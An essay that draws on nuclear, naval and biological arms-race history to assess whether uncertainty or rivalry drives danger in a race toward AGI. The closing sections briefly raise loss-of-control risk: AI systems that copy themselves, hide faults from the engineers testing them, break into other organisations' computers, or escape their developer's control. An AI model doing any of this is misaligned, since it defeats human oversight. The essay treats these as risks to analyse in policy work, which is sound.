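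The Allies learned this slowly. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German program was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, refused to rely on this conclusion because the British had found no bomb project but could not prove that there wasn't one. In November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

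The project continued anyway. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had told congressmen in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no German bomb. The Americans had begun the project to deter Germany from using a bomb, but they finished it to use one against Japan, which had none.

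The case supports Kreps's account of how races begin, since officials who couldn't see a rival's progress assumed the worst. It offers less support for her remedy, because by the time officials learned of the rival's actual progress, the project had a huge budget and thousands of staff, and they had another use for the bomb.

More openness might also have made the race closer. Szilard had persuaded American scientists to keep their atomic research secret, so the Germans could not discover their mistake about graphite by reading the journals. If the Americans had published their results, Germany might have built a working reactor during the war. A rival in peacetime can also use disclosed research to catch up.

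### The American monopoly

After the war, American analysts made the opposite mistake. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the CIA office responsible for predicting the first Soviet bomb. In October 1946 the office expected one between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 it doubted that the Soviets could produce one before 1953. In July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and it repeated this forecast on August 24, 1949.

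The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. About three weeks after the test, the office's analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to the National Security Archive. President Truman announced the test three days after that.

The analysts relied mainly on estimates of how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. Prewar surveys suggested that it had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had taken control of supplies elsewhere and restricted exports of the necessary equipment. The analysts also expected the Soviets to take about as long as the Americans had, although Soviet scientists had help from spies and captured Germans and already knew that a bomb would work.

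There was evidence that the Soviets were further ahead. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium. The analysts decided that their figures for Soviet ore were more reliable. In June 1947 their worst-case estimate for the first Soviet bomb was January 1950, four months after the Soviets actually tested one.

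Houghton's dissertation shows that American intelligence correctly judged the German program in 1944 but expected the Soviet bomb almost four years too late. This contrast is a problem for Kreps's premise that states assume the worst when they cannot see a rival's progress. American officials did assume the worst about Germany in 1942, but in 1947 they assumed something close to the best about the Soviet Union. In both cases they judged the rival's program by their own, which made the Germans look too advanced and the Soviets too slow. War may explain part of the difference, since a government already fighting has more to lose by underestimating its enemy.

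The mistake may have made war less likely, because a threat that seemed six or seven years away gave the government little reason to hurry. Some Americans did want to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy an unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Open calls for a preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. In April 1950, NSC 68, a government policy paper, considered and rejected a preventive attack. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned the idea.

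This fits the bargaining example, in which accurate news about a rival makes an attack more tempting. But it is weak evidence, because the United States had other reasons not to attack. It had few bombs in the late 1940s, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

Uncertainty also doesn't explain why the Soviet Union wanted a bomb so urgently. Stalin signed the order for it on August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. He knew what the Americans had, because they had just used it and his spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. He was responding to American strength, which no disclosure by the United States would have removed.

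Stalin also thought secrecy would slow the race. According to *JOE-1* (2009), Soviet leaders concealed their test to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up its weapons program. They didn't know the Americans could detect nuclear explosions. Their worry was well founded, because Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* records that the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, only nine months after the first American test, and surprised Washington again.

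During its nuclear monopoly, the United States didn't know how close the Soviet Union was to building a bomb. This slowed the American response for a few years, and the race sped up once the United States found out. The monopoly therefore supports the view that rivalry is the problem more than the view that uncertainty is.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s American estimates became too high again. At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same ten heavy bombers over the reviewing stand six times (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), and American advocates of air power demanded faster production at home. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, analysts later blamed this deception for the "bomber gap".

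The US Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of its new Bison bombers. In the summer of 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says that the pictures settled how many bombers existed. It was still uncertain how many the Soviets would build. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* shows that the official 1957 estimate still predicted 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. The 1958 estimate cut this to between 100 and 200.

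By then Washington was more worried about missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that it was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint a CIA history that sets the forecasts approved in February 1960 beside the number of ICBM launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

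| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Intelligence community's forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* forecast at least 35 times too many Soviet missiles for mid-1961. It warned that by 1961 these missiles would be an "extremely dangerous threat" to American bomber bases, so officials feared that a surprise attack could destroy much of the US nuclear force on the ground. After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once.

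Some analysts had doubts. The CIA's specialists estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sign of them. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. But the U-2 had not photographed large areas of the Soviet Union, so nobody could rule out missiles there.

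Satellites solved this problem. In August 1960, the Corona program's first fully successful flight produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing. That September, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The actual number was 91, so better photographs had also led to a much better forecast.

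The Soviet-American arms race is Kreps's best example. Soviet secrecy kept the Americans from knowing how many missiles Khrushchev had, and his boasts made them fear the worst, so they built weapons in response to missiles that mostly didn't exist. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

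Budget interests, as well as uncertainty, inflated American estimates of Soviet missiles. In 1960 the Air Force, which would get most of the money for bombers and land-based missiles, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which were competing for the same budget, looked at much the same evidence and expected about 50. Both estimates were far too high, but the services with less to gain from a high estimate were closer. When the other agencies accepted the new evidence in September 1961, the Air Force still insisted that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

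Better information also did not stop the American buildup. The United States had known since 1961 that it was ahead, yet it went from ten of its new Minuteman missiles in October 1962 to 1,000 five years later. Some of these programs were already under way, and the Soviets were by then building more missiles too. McNamara's explanation for the size of the arsenal may also have been more flattering than saying that politics and momentum had driven it.

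The missile race also caused the kind of accident that Brundage fears. In October 1960 Soviet engineers, hurrying to test a new ICBM, repaired a fault while the missile stood fully fueled on the launch pad. It exploded and killed dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Soviet leaders knew their existing missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, which gave them a reason to rush its replacement.

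The United States settled the missile gap controversy by observing the Soviet Union without its consent. The Soviets protested that U-2 flights violated their territory, and President Eisenhower suspended the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterward. Kreps hopes that states will disclose signs of progress because both sides benefit, but in this case the United States gathered the information covertly, and its efforts caused a crisis before they prevented one.

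### Cuba

Cuba is the hardest of Kreps's crises to classify, because Khrushchev sent missiles there after the Americans had learned the truth about his ICBMs. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric made American superiority public in a speech on October 21, 1961. He later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the administration had wanted to reassure its allies and, particularly after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba that year, to influence Khrushchev.

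Khrushchev had always known that he was behind. Now he knew that the Americans knew it too, and that bluffing about ICBMs would no longer protect him. His experts told him that he would have to wait years for a large and reliable force. Weapons and Warfare puts the Soviet arsenal in October 1962 at about 20 unreliable ICBMs, compared with 160 American ones. (The CIA's later count, in the table above, gives 38 Soviet launchers for that summer.)

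Khrushchev had plenty of shorter-range missiles, however. In September 1961 the United States estimated that he had 250 to 300 launchers for them, most within range of Europe and none able to reach the United States from Soviet territory. If he moved some of the missiles to Cuba, he could threaten American cities without waiting for new ICBMs.

On this reading, the crisis arose because both sides saw the balance clearly, and the weaker side took a risk to change it. The speech may have frightened Moscow as well as embarrassed it. The Soviet defense minister responded by accusing the United States of preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The fear had some basis, because the satellite images used to count the Soviet launchers also showed where they were.

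But Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from another invasion, and he resented the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* argues that the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that didn't exist, contributed to the American decision to put 60 Thor missiles in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey. If so, American uncertainty about Soviet missile strength helped lead to the crisis.

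Khrushchev also misjudged Kennedy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Bay of Pigs and a summit in Vienna had convinced him that the president was weak, and at the end of 1961 he told Soviet officials that Kennedy would do anything to prevent a nuclear war. Soviet inferiority in ICBMs gave Khrushchev a reason to send missiles to Cuba, but he might not have sent them if he had expected Kennedy to risk a war over them. His decision seems to have depended both on knowing that he was behind in ICBMs and on being unsure of Kennedy's resolve.

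Once the Cuban missile crisis was under way, uncertainty was the greater danger. According to the National Security Archive, American officials barred U-2 flights directly over Cuba from September 10, 1962, because they feared an incident, and changed their minds only on October 9. A flight five days later photographed the missile sites. Kennedy's advisers then debated whether to bomb the sites or invade the island. They did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which could have turned an invasion into a nuclear war.

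Secrecy helped in one respect. Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives, points out that Khrushchev and Fidel Castro didn't know the Americans had found the missile sites, so Kennedy's advisers had almost a week to argue before he announced the discovery. If they had known immediately, Kennedy might have had to decide much sooner.

The settlement addressed each side's fears. The Soviets removed their missiles from Cuba, and in return, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, the United States agreed to withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey and publicly promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy had learned from better intelligence what was in Cuba, but he still needed a bargain to get the missiles removed.

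Kreps's other two crises, Berlin and Korea, fit her argument in different ways. Khrushchev began pressing the West over Berlin in 1958, when many Americans believed his claims about missiles. Bird and Bird note that the new estimate in 1961 exposed his deception just as the Berlin crisis was reaching its peak. This suggests uncertainty had given him leverage. Korea had less to do with the size of arsenals. Stalin approved the North Korean invasion in 1950 apparently because he expected the United States to stay out, so the mistake was again about intentions.

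### Why the crises became rarer

After 1962 the superpowers came close to nuclear war much less often. Better information, secure second-strike forces and arms control agreements may all have contributed, and the order in which they arrived helps to distinguish their effects.

By September 1961, American analysts believed that they would detect any major new program of Soviet missile construction, so they no longer had to base their plans on the largest force the Soviets might have. But this information alone did not prevent the Cuban missile crisis thirteen months later.

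Reconnaissance may even have been destabilizing at first. The Soviet missile sites of 1961 were few and unprotected, so a government that could photograph them also had a list of targets. Being visible is much safer for a state whose weapons could survive an attack.

By the early 1960s, the United States had missiles on submarines and in hardened silos that could survive a first strike. The Soviet Union did not have a comparable force until later in the decade. Secure second-strike forces therefore do more to explain why the calm lasted than why it began. They also made it less dangerous to misjudge the size of a rival's arsenal. If a country can retaliate with a hundred missiles after the worst attack its rival could launch, it matters much less whether the rival has 200 missiles or 400. The two governments could then tolerate some of the uncertainty that had frightened them in the 1950s.

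In June 1963, soon after the crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications link, and that August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The fright of the crisis probably changed both governments' behavior more than either agreement did. They did not agree to formal limits on missiles until 1972. Without satellites, neither government could have been confident that the other was complying with those limits, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

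As the arms race continued, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the number of ICBMs around 1970, and the two countries' combined stockpiles grew until the mid-1980s. Yet the 1970s seem to have been less dangerous than the 1950s, probably because neither side could expect to win by building more weapons. This counts against the simplest argument against racing, that it is enough to cause crises, but it is not reassuring if AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage.

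By 1983, satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missiles quite accurately, but photographs of launchers could not show whether the other side meant to use them. That November, some Soviet officials feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how close this came to war.

In September 1961, the United States could suddenly see the Soviet missile force, while both countries kept building. The years before and after are the closest nuclear history comes to a test of how visibility affects danger while the race stays the same. The immediate result was a more dangerous crisis than any before it, followed by a long quieter period. That quieter period partly supports Kreps's argument, but it also depended on weapons that could survive an attack.

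### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

The early years of the nuclear arms races are a better guide to AI than the later Cold War, because governments then couldn't reliably see their rivals' progress. Nobody outside the German program could tell how it was doing in 1942, and nobody could count Soviet missiles reliably before reconnaissance satellites. Kreps's contrast between missiles, which rivals can count, and AI, which they can't, fits only the later period. In the early years, governments badly overestimated some rivals and badly underestimated others, which suggests that a government unable to see inside a rival's AI laboratories might just as easily be complacent as afraid.

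Analysts who judge Chinese AI by its supply of advanced chips could make much the same mistake as the CIA made about uranium. The CIA's analysts could not see Soviet progress, so they estimated it from the supply of uranium, which was scarce and which the West was trying to control. As they became more confident that the controls were working, they moved their forecast later. But the Soviets had found uranium the analysts didn't know about, and they made do with much lower-quality ore. A Chinese laboratory might likewise get chips by unknown routes or find ways to do more with weaker ones.

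A nuclear test also showed who had the bomb. In 1949 American instruments detected signs of a Soviet explosion, and within weeks this ended three years of argument about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. A developer could reach AGI without producing any such signal, and governments that define AGI differently might not accept the developer's announcement. Belief in the missile gap ended when photographs showed that the Soviet Union had very few launchers, but AGI has no obvious unit to count.

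After August 1945 everyone also knew roughly what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Governments were still unsure how many bombs a rival had, how soon it would have more and whether it would use them. The nuclear cases therefore provide little evidence about the third kind of uncertainty, what AGI would do for its owner. A possible exception is the period from 1939 to 1942, when the Germans and Americans had much the same physics but reached opposite conclusions about whether a bomb was worth the effort.

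The role of companies is another difference. The Soviet state decided how many launchers to build, so the four it had in 1961 were evidence of its policy, whereas a company's data center may reflect only what its customers want. Khrushchev exaggerated to frighten other governments, but a chief executive may do it to raise money. A foreign intelligence service therefore has to work out whether an executive's claim is true and whether it has anything to do with the state.

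Nuclear history is least useful on loss of control, because the nuclear powers never had to manage a weapon that could copy itself, hide a fault from the engineers testing it or break into another organization's computers. Brundage is concerned about AI systems that might do all three. The explosion that killed Nedelin shows the harm haste can do with a dangerous machine, but the damage ended at the launch site.

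## What do other arms races show?

Uncertainty and rivalry are easier to tell apart in some older arms races than in the Cold War. In 1909 Britain built more warships because it didn't know how fast Germany was building its own. Germany risked a war in 1914 partly because it could see that Russia's military was growing stronger.

### The naval scare of 1909

Britain and Germany were competing to build dreadnoughts, a type of large, heavily armed warship that Britain had introduced in 1906. German law set a public timetable for building them, so the British could work out years ahead how many they would face. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes what happened when the British stopped trusting that timetable.

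In the autumn of 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, learned that Germany had promised contracts for two of the next year's ships about six months early, before the German parliament had voted the money. If Germany began ships early it might also finish them early, and the British lead could shrink before Britain had time to respond. Seligmann gives these numbers for the spring of 1912:

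| Dreadnoughts by spring 1912 | Number |
|---|---|
| Germany, on its published timetable | 13 |
| Germany, as the Admiralty feared | 17 |
| Germany, in the Admiralty's worst case | 21 |
| Germany, in fact | 10 |
| Britain, as expected during the scare | 18 |

Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. In 1909 the public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government planned four ships, with four more if needed. That July the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, announced that Britain would build all eight, according to *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* in Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament.

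The intelligence itself was good. A Berlin newspaper had reported the early orders, and the British naval attaché confirmed them. Trevor Dawson, an arms manufacturer, gathered information for the Admiralty. When a shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship. He also reported that the German arms firm Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for six months' work, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year. At the end of March 1909, Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval program, admitted that he had promised the contracts early.

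But neither ship entered service early. Tirpitz said he had wanted a better price, and that one of the yards had started work to avoid laying off its men. The Admiralty had probably heard a similar explanation the previous August from its departing attaché, who attributed the early start to a slump in trade. But its leaders no longer believed German assurances. "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!" wrote Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy.

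The British Admiralty also misjudged how fast Germany could build battleships. The director of naval intelligence thought it could start eight or nine a year and finish each in 30 to 36 months, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship. British visitors had seen the excellent shipyards and gun factories, but not the navy's cumbersome purchasing rules or the late deliveries of armor from a monopoly supplier. The Admiralty could see some of what the program needed and guessed the rest, as the CIA later did when it judged the Soviet bomb program by its uranium.

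The correction came too late to save any money. In March 1910 McKenna counted thirteen German dreadnoughts finished or under construction and said that Germany had not yet ordered the next four (Hansard, 1910). Since a large ship took at least three years to build, Germany could hardly have seventeen by the spring of 1912. But Britain had already ordered its four extra ships that January. In 1911 a member of Parliament asked why the government had gone ahead with them if it accepted Germany's assurance that it would have no more than thirteen, and McKenna replied that a full answer would be too long (Hansard, 1911). At the end of February 1912, Germany had nine dreadnoughts in commission and Britain had fifteen complete, not counting the four extra ships, which were still unfinished (Hansard, 1912).

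This is good evidence for Kreps's claim that states arm when they can't see what a rival is doing. In March 1909, according to The Spectator (1909), McKenna told Parliament that the difficulty was not knowing how fast Germany was building. But in a speech that July, he also complained about shipbuilding that everyone could see. Over three years Britain had laid down only eight large armored ships, hoping that others would follow its example, while Germany had laid down eleven. Accurate information might have saved Britain the cost of four ships, but it wouldn't have ended the race.

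The scare did not lead directly to war either. Germany gave its army priority over its navy in the winter of 1911–12, and the naval race was losing momentum by 1914. But the scare left the British more ready to fight Germany when war came.

### Russia's recovery and the war of 1914

In 1914 Germany was worried about a change on land that was much easier to see, the recovery of Russia's army. Defeat by Japan in 1905 had left Russia too weak to threaten anyone, but good harvests from 1909 helped pay for rebuilding. Stevenson (2016) describes the main steps in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*. In 1910 Russia reorganized its army so that it could mobilize faster. In 1913 it agreed with France on new railways that would carry its troops to the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917–18. On July 7, 1914, nine days after the assassination of the Austrian archduke, the Russian parliament gave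 final approval to the "Great Programme", a four-year expansion of the army.

Germany knew most of this. Legislatures debated army laws in public, and the German General Staff already had a paper, dated July 4, on "the growing power of Russia".

Germany appeared to have a military advantage, but only a temporary one. Its army had largely completed its 1913 expansion, while two thirds of France's serving soldiers were new conscripts and France had little heavy artillery. The French reforms would take effect by 1916, followed by the Russian railways and the Great Programme. Germany would also struggle to afford another round of military spending. General Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had explained the army's advantages to the chancellor that March.

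This resembles the bargaining example in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Greater openness about the Russian program would not have reassured Berlin, since Berlin feared the program itself. Stevenson concludes that both sides saw Germany and Austria-Hungary declining and their opponents rising, and that this encouraged the declining powers first to risk a war and then to accept one. Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, also thinks German fear of Russian armaments contributed heavily to the war.

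Although the two sides agreed about the future, they disagreed about who would win a war in 1914. French staff officers had begun to think in 1911–12 that France and Russia could defeat Germany, and they passed their optimism on to the Russians. In July 1914 the Russian war and navy ministers supported a firm line, while the Prussian war minister advised that his army was ready. At least one side was wrong, so some of the danger came from mistakes about the current military balance, which better information might in principle have corrected.

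Historians also disagree about how much the shift in power explains. Stevenson calls the arms race a necessary condition for the First World War, but not a sufficient explanation of it. He doesn't think the evidence proves that German leaders rearmed to start a general war. Germany had watched Russia recover since 1910 but didn't go to war in the crises of 1911 and 1912–13, so the shift alone can't have caused the war.

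According to H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but argues that Russian and French leaders were thinking in similar terms. If he is right, the declining side was not the only one considering whether to fight sooner rather than later. An article in Military Strategy Magazine disputes that fear of falling behind in the arms race drove Germany's decisions, and traces the race itself to the strategies the great powers had adopted. On that view, slowing the race would not have addressed the strategies behind it.

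Stevenson compares 1914 with two earlier arms races between France and Germany. Before the war of 1870, the French had a good idea of how large their rival's army was but misjudged what it could do. They estimated that Prussia had 1.2 million trained soldiers, and the German states mobilized 1.184 million. Even so, the French war minister told his colleagues that their army was ready "to the last gaiter button", and he had some reason for confidence because French infantry had a better rifle. But German railways and planning gave the Germans twice as many troops in the opening battles.

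In 1870, Moltke's uncle, who then headed the Prussian General Staff, preferred to fight before France could improve its army, yet Stevenson thinks Prussia's advantage had not significantly eroded. Fear of decline can therefore encourage war even when it is mistaken, as Kreps would expect, and it was no less dangerous in 1914, when it was correct.

The other race, from 1887 to 1893, also combined rising army budgets with diplomatic tension, but it ended in a fairly stable balance at a higher level of armament. Stevenson thinks the danger in 1870 and 1914 came when one side seemed about to overtake the other, though three races are too few to prove it.

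### Counting arms races and wars

Political scientists have tried to settle the matter with larger numbers. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965, and asked whether an arms race had come before each one. Paul Diehl recoded the evidence in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) and found a much weaker connection:

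| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Much of the difference comes from how Wallace and Diehl counted the world wars. Wallace treated each pair of opponents as a separate case. A war between three allies and two enemies could therefore count as six wars and, if the countries had been arming beforehand, as six apparent confirmations that arms races lead to war. Diehl combined such cases. He also required both sides to have been building up by an average of at least 8 percent a year over three years, whereas Wallace's index could give a high score when only one side was arming quickly.

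In Diehl's data, disputes that followed an arms race became wars almost twice as often as other disputes, so the result doesn't show that arms races are harmless. But only three of those disputes became wars, and one more or one fewer would have changed the rate from 25 percent to 33 or 17.

Susan Sample returned to the debate in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and in later work covering disputes up to the early 1990s. She found that military buildups by both sides made escalation more likely before the Second World War, but the link largely disappeared afterward. Nuclear deterrence is a plausible reason, so it matters whether deterrence would survive AGI.

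All these studies look only at disputes, so they can't show whether arms races frighten countries into avoiding disputes or cause disputes that would not otherwise have happened. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) therefore examined pairs of states that regarded each other as rivals, whether or not they were in a dispute. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

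Even this may not show that the arms races caused the wars, because hostile states both arm and fight. Suppose there are 100 tense pairs of states and 100 calm ones. Half the tense pairs race, and a tenth of the calm pairs do. Whether or not they race, 30 percent of tense pairs and 2 percent of calm pairs go to war. The 60 racing pairs would then have about 15 wars, a rate of 25 percent, and the other 140 pairs would have about 17, a rate of 12 percent. Racing would have caused none of this gap, which is much like the one Diehl found.

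Studying only rivals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some rivals are more hostile than others. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) found in *Just Part of the Game?* that arms races were associated with war mainly in rivalries that had already lasted a long time. The rivalry between the United States and China might count as long-running or fairly new, depending on when one dates its start.

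On balance, these studies support Brundage a little more than Kreps, because they find some connection between racing and war. But they can't properly compare the two dangers. They measure spending and troop numbers but not how much each government knew about the other, so they can't separate races in which the rivals were well informed about each other from races in which they weren't.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

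A secret buildup may not appear in such data. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. The convention did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its program, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

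Some of those involved believed that the Americans were also cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, described this belief in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). American intelligence may have encouraged it. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the United States had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American program. If so, the United States lied to make the Soviet Union waste money, and the Soviets responded by building real weapons.

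This is one of the best examples Kreps could find of a race that depended on ignorance, because the United States had already dropped out. But information might not have been enough to stop it. Alibek visited former American weapons sites in December 1991 and came away convinced that the American program was over. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying that it existed. Scientists and officers had built careers on the Soviet program, and the belief that the Americans were cheating was useful to them.

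The case also shows that an agreement may not stop a race. The competition had formally ended, but without inspections the Soviet Union could keep racing and could assume that the United States was doing the same. This is why Brundage's proposals depend on verification.

Western governments suspected a Soviet biological weapons program but had little idea of its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The news didn't cause a crisis, though it might have been more dangerous in 1983. By 1989 the Cold War was ending, and the British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the program in private.

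By then the program had caused a serious accident. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and estimated that less than a gram of spores might have leaked. According to Alibek, a worker removed a clogged air filter and left a note about it, but his supervisor didn't record this in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

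Such an accident could happen in a laboratory with no rival, so it is doubtful evidence that racing causes accidents. The clearer fault was secrecy. Officials who would not admit that the plant made weapons could not tell doctors what they were treating, and laboratories in other countries could not learn from the mistake. An AI developer that hid a failure from its rivals would create a similar problem.

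Anthrax rarely spreads from one person to another, so the outbreak ended with the people and animals that the spores had reached. Smallpox does spread between people, and in 1971 it killed three in Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan. A former Soviet official later attributed the outbreak to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea, though the cause is still disputed. The authorities stopped it with quarantine and mass vaccination. They had a vaccine because smallpox was an old disease, whereas nobody has a comparable remedy for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Past arms races therefore give some idea of how accidents begin, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how likely an accident is to spread too far to recover from.

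## Would a government attack a rival to stop it reaching AGI?

Kreps and Brundage fear that a government will attack a rival to stop it from reaching AGI. No government is known to have bombed a data center for this reason, so the evidence comes from arguments about how AGI could affect nuclear deterrence and from past attacks on suspected weapons programs.

### Could AGI defeat a nuclear power?

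The usual motive for such an attack is fear that the rival would use AGI to dominate everyone else. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state with well-protected nuclear weapons has little reason to fear this. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a richer or better-armed opponent still can't safely invade it. To escape this nuclear threat, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them.

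A government launching a first strike would have to find and destroy its rival's submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them together. An air traffic system is also very complex, but it runs every day, so its operators can learn from mistakes. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate a first strike's chance of success.

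An attacker would need to be almost perfect to destroy all of a rival's weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has hidden 300 weapons separately and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be only about 5 percent. Even with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each weapon, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one survived.

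This calculation treats every weapon as a separate problem, but AGI might find a flaw that affects them all, such as one in the network that carries launch orders. Fearon expects the damage from exploiting such a flaw to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. States threatened by AGI would also have reason to disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

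The defender can also make the search harder. Fearon relies partly on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine data from enough sensors to tell real weapons from decoys. If AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal, where enemy ships and submarines couldn't follow.

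Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and even a shield that stopped every missile wouldn't stop a small bomb smuggled into the country in advance. Drug smugglers get large shipments past border guards, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there. Russia also seems to have worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses can't intercept, partly because it worried about American missile defense.

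AGI could still give a state a large advantage in a war. It might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, or help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent didn't consider vital. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state that is far behind in AI can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. On this view, a government whose rival is about to reach AGI may face a serious disadvantage but not conquest, so it has no good reason to start a war.

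I think that's a strong argument about conquest, but it leaves two gaps.

Countermeasures take time, so a state with a small or poorly hidden nuclear force might be vulnerable for some years. Fearon concedes that trying to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous, and that a better chance of success could tempt leaders to strike first in a crisis.

Fearon's argument also doesn't cover loss of control, on which he says he has no considered view. The submarines that can deter a government may not deter an AI system that has escaped its control. A government could accept everything he says about deterrence and still want to destroy a foreign laboratory that seemed about to lose control of its AI.

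### What leaders believe

Mueller replies that leaders will act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. LawAI, which studies law and AI, thinks the most important strategic question is whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence, and complains that discussions of military AGI generally ignore it. If leaders ignore that question too, Fearon's argument won't restrain them. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon but warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to act in a crisis.

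Officials would also have to decide whom to believe. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, participants had to judge whether China's timelines were realistic and whether to trust the technical claims of an American company that wanted government support. Such a company knows more than the officials, but it has a reason to make the threat sound urgent.

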